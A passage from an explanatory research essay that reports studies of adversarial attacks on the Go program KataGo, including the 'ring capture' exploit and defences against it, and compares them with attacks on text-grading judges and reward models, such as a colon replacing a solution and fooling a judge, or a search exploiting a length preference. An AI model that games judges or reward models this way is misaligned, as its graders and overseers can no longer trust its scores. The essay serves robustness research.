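In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions that contained the weakness. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games when KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. After more training against the new versions, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing a ring of stones.

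*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. One alternated nine times between training the adversary and training the program. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer trained only on its own games.

| Program | Positions examined per move | Adversary | Games the adversary won |
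|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Retrained, ring capture | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | New strategy without a ring | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Retrained, ring capture | 56% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | From the ninth round, ring capture | 42% |
| After nine rounds | 512 | Newly trained, ring capture | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Retrained, ring capture | 78% |

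The defences had some effect. The program trained for nine rounds usually beat the adversaries it had already played, and the newly trained adversary that won 81% of games at 512 positions won only 4% at 4,096. But training against one version of the ring strategy didn't protect the programs against other versions, even though they look similar to people.

Without retraining, the original adversary also won 2.5% of games against the vision transformer when the transformer examined 512 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues therefore rule out convolutional networks as the cause and suspect self-play training, in which a program plays only opponents that have the same weaknesses.

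Most of the effective adversaries captured rings, but most of the searches started from an adversary that already used this strategy. Two started from an earlier version that had not yet learned it. One of them found ring captures again, and the other found a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The ring weakness clearly recurs across programs, but there is less evidence that independent searches tend to find it.

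### Where the comparison with images weakens

Text has no equivalent of a norm budget because it changes by whole words or symbols, and deleting one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Replacing an entire solution with a colon is a large change, and it changes the correct grade. The judge misses an obvious difference, whereas an image classifier reacts to a difference that it should ignore.

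Replacing words with synonyms is perhaps the closest thing in text to a small perturbation. In Bukharin and colleagues' synthetic test, this method never met the strict standard for success, because the altered responses were seldom much worse than the originals. Researchers also can't take the difference between two text responses and add it to a third, so the geometric measurements made on images have no direct counterpart for text.

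Tseng and colleagues had to define robustness in Go without a norm budget, so they asked whether a program avoids game-losing blunders that a human would not make, how much computation an attacker needs to train a winning adversary, and whether the program can overcome its weaknesses by looking further ahead. The results therefore depend on how much computation each side has, which makes win rates hard to compare with fooling rates.

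Some of the faults are also biases that people can describe and check for. A preference for long summaries exists before any search begins, and reward models trained on the same human choices can share it without having aligned decision boundaries. A fault that people can describe may still be hard to remove. People can easily teach a beginner to avoid the ring capture in Go, but KataGo still lost most of its games to one version of it after more than a year of training on such positions.
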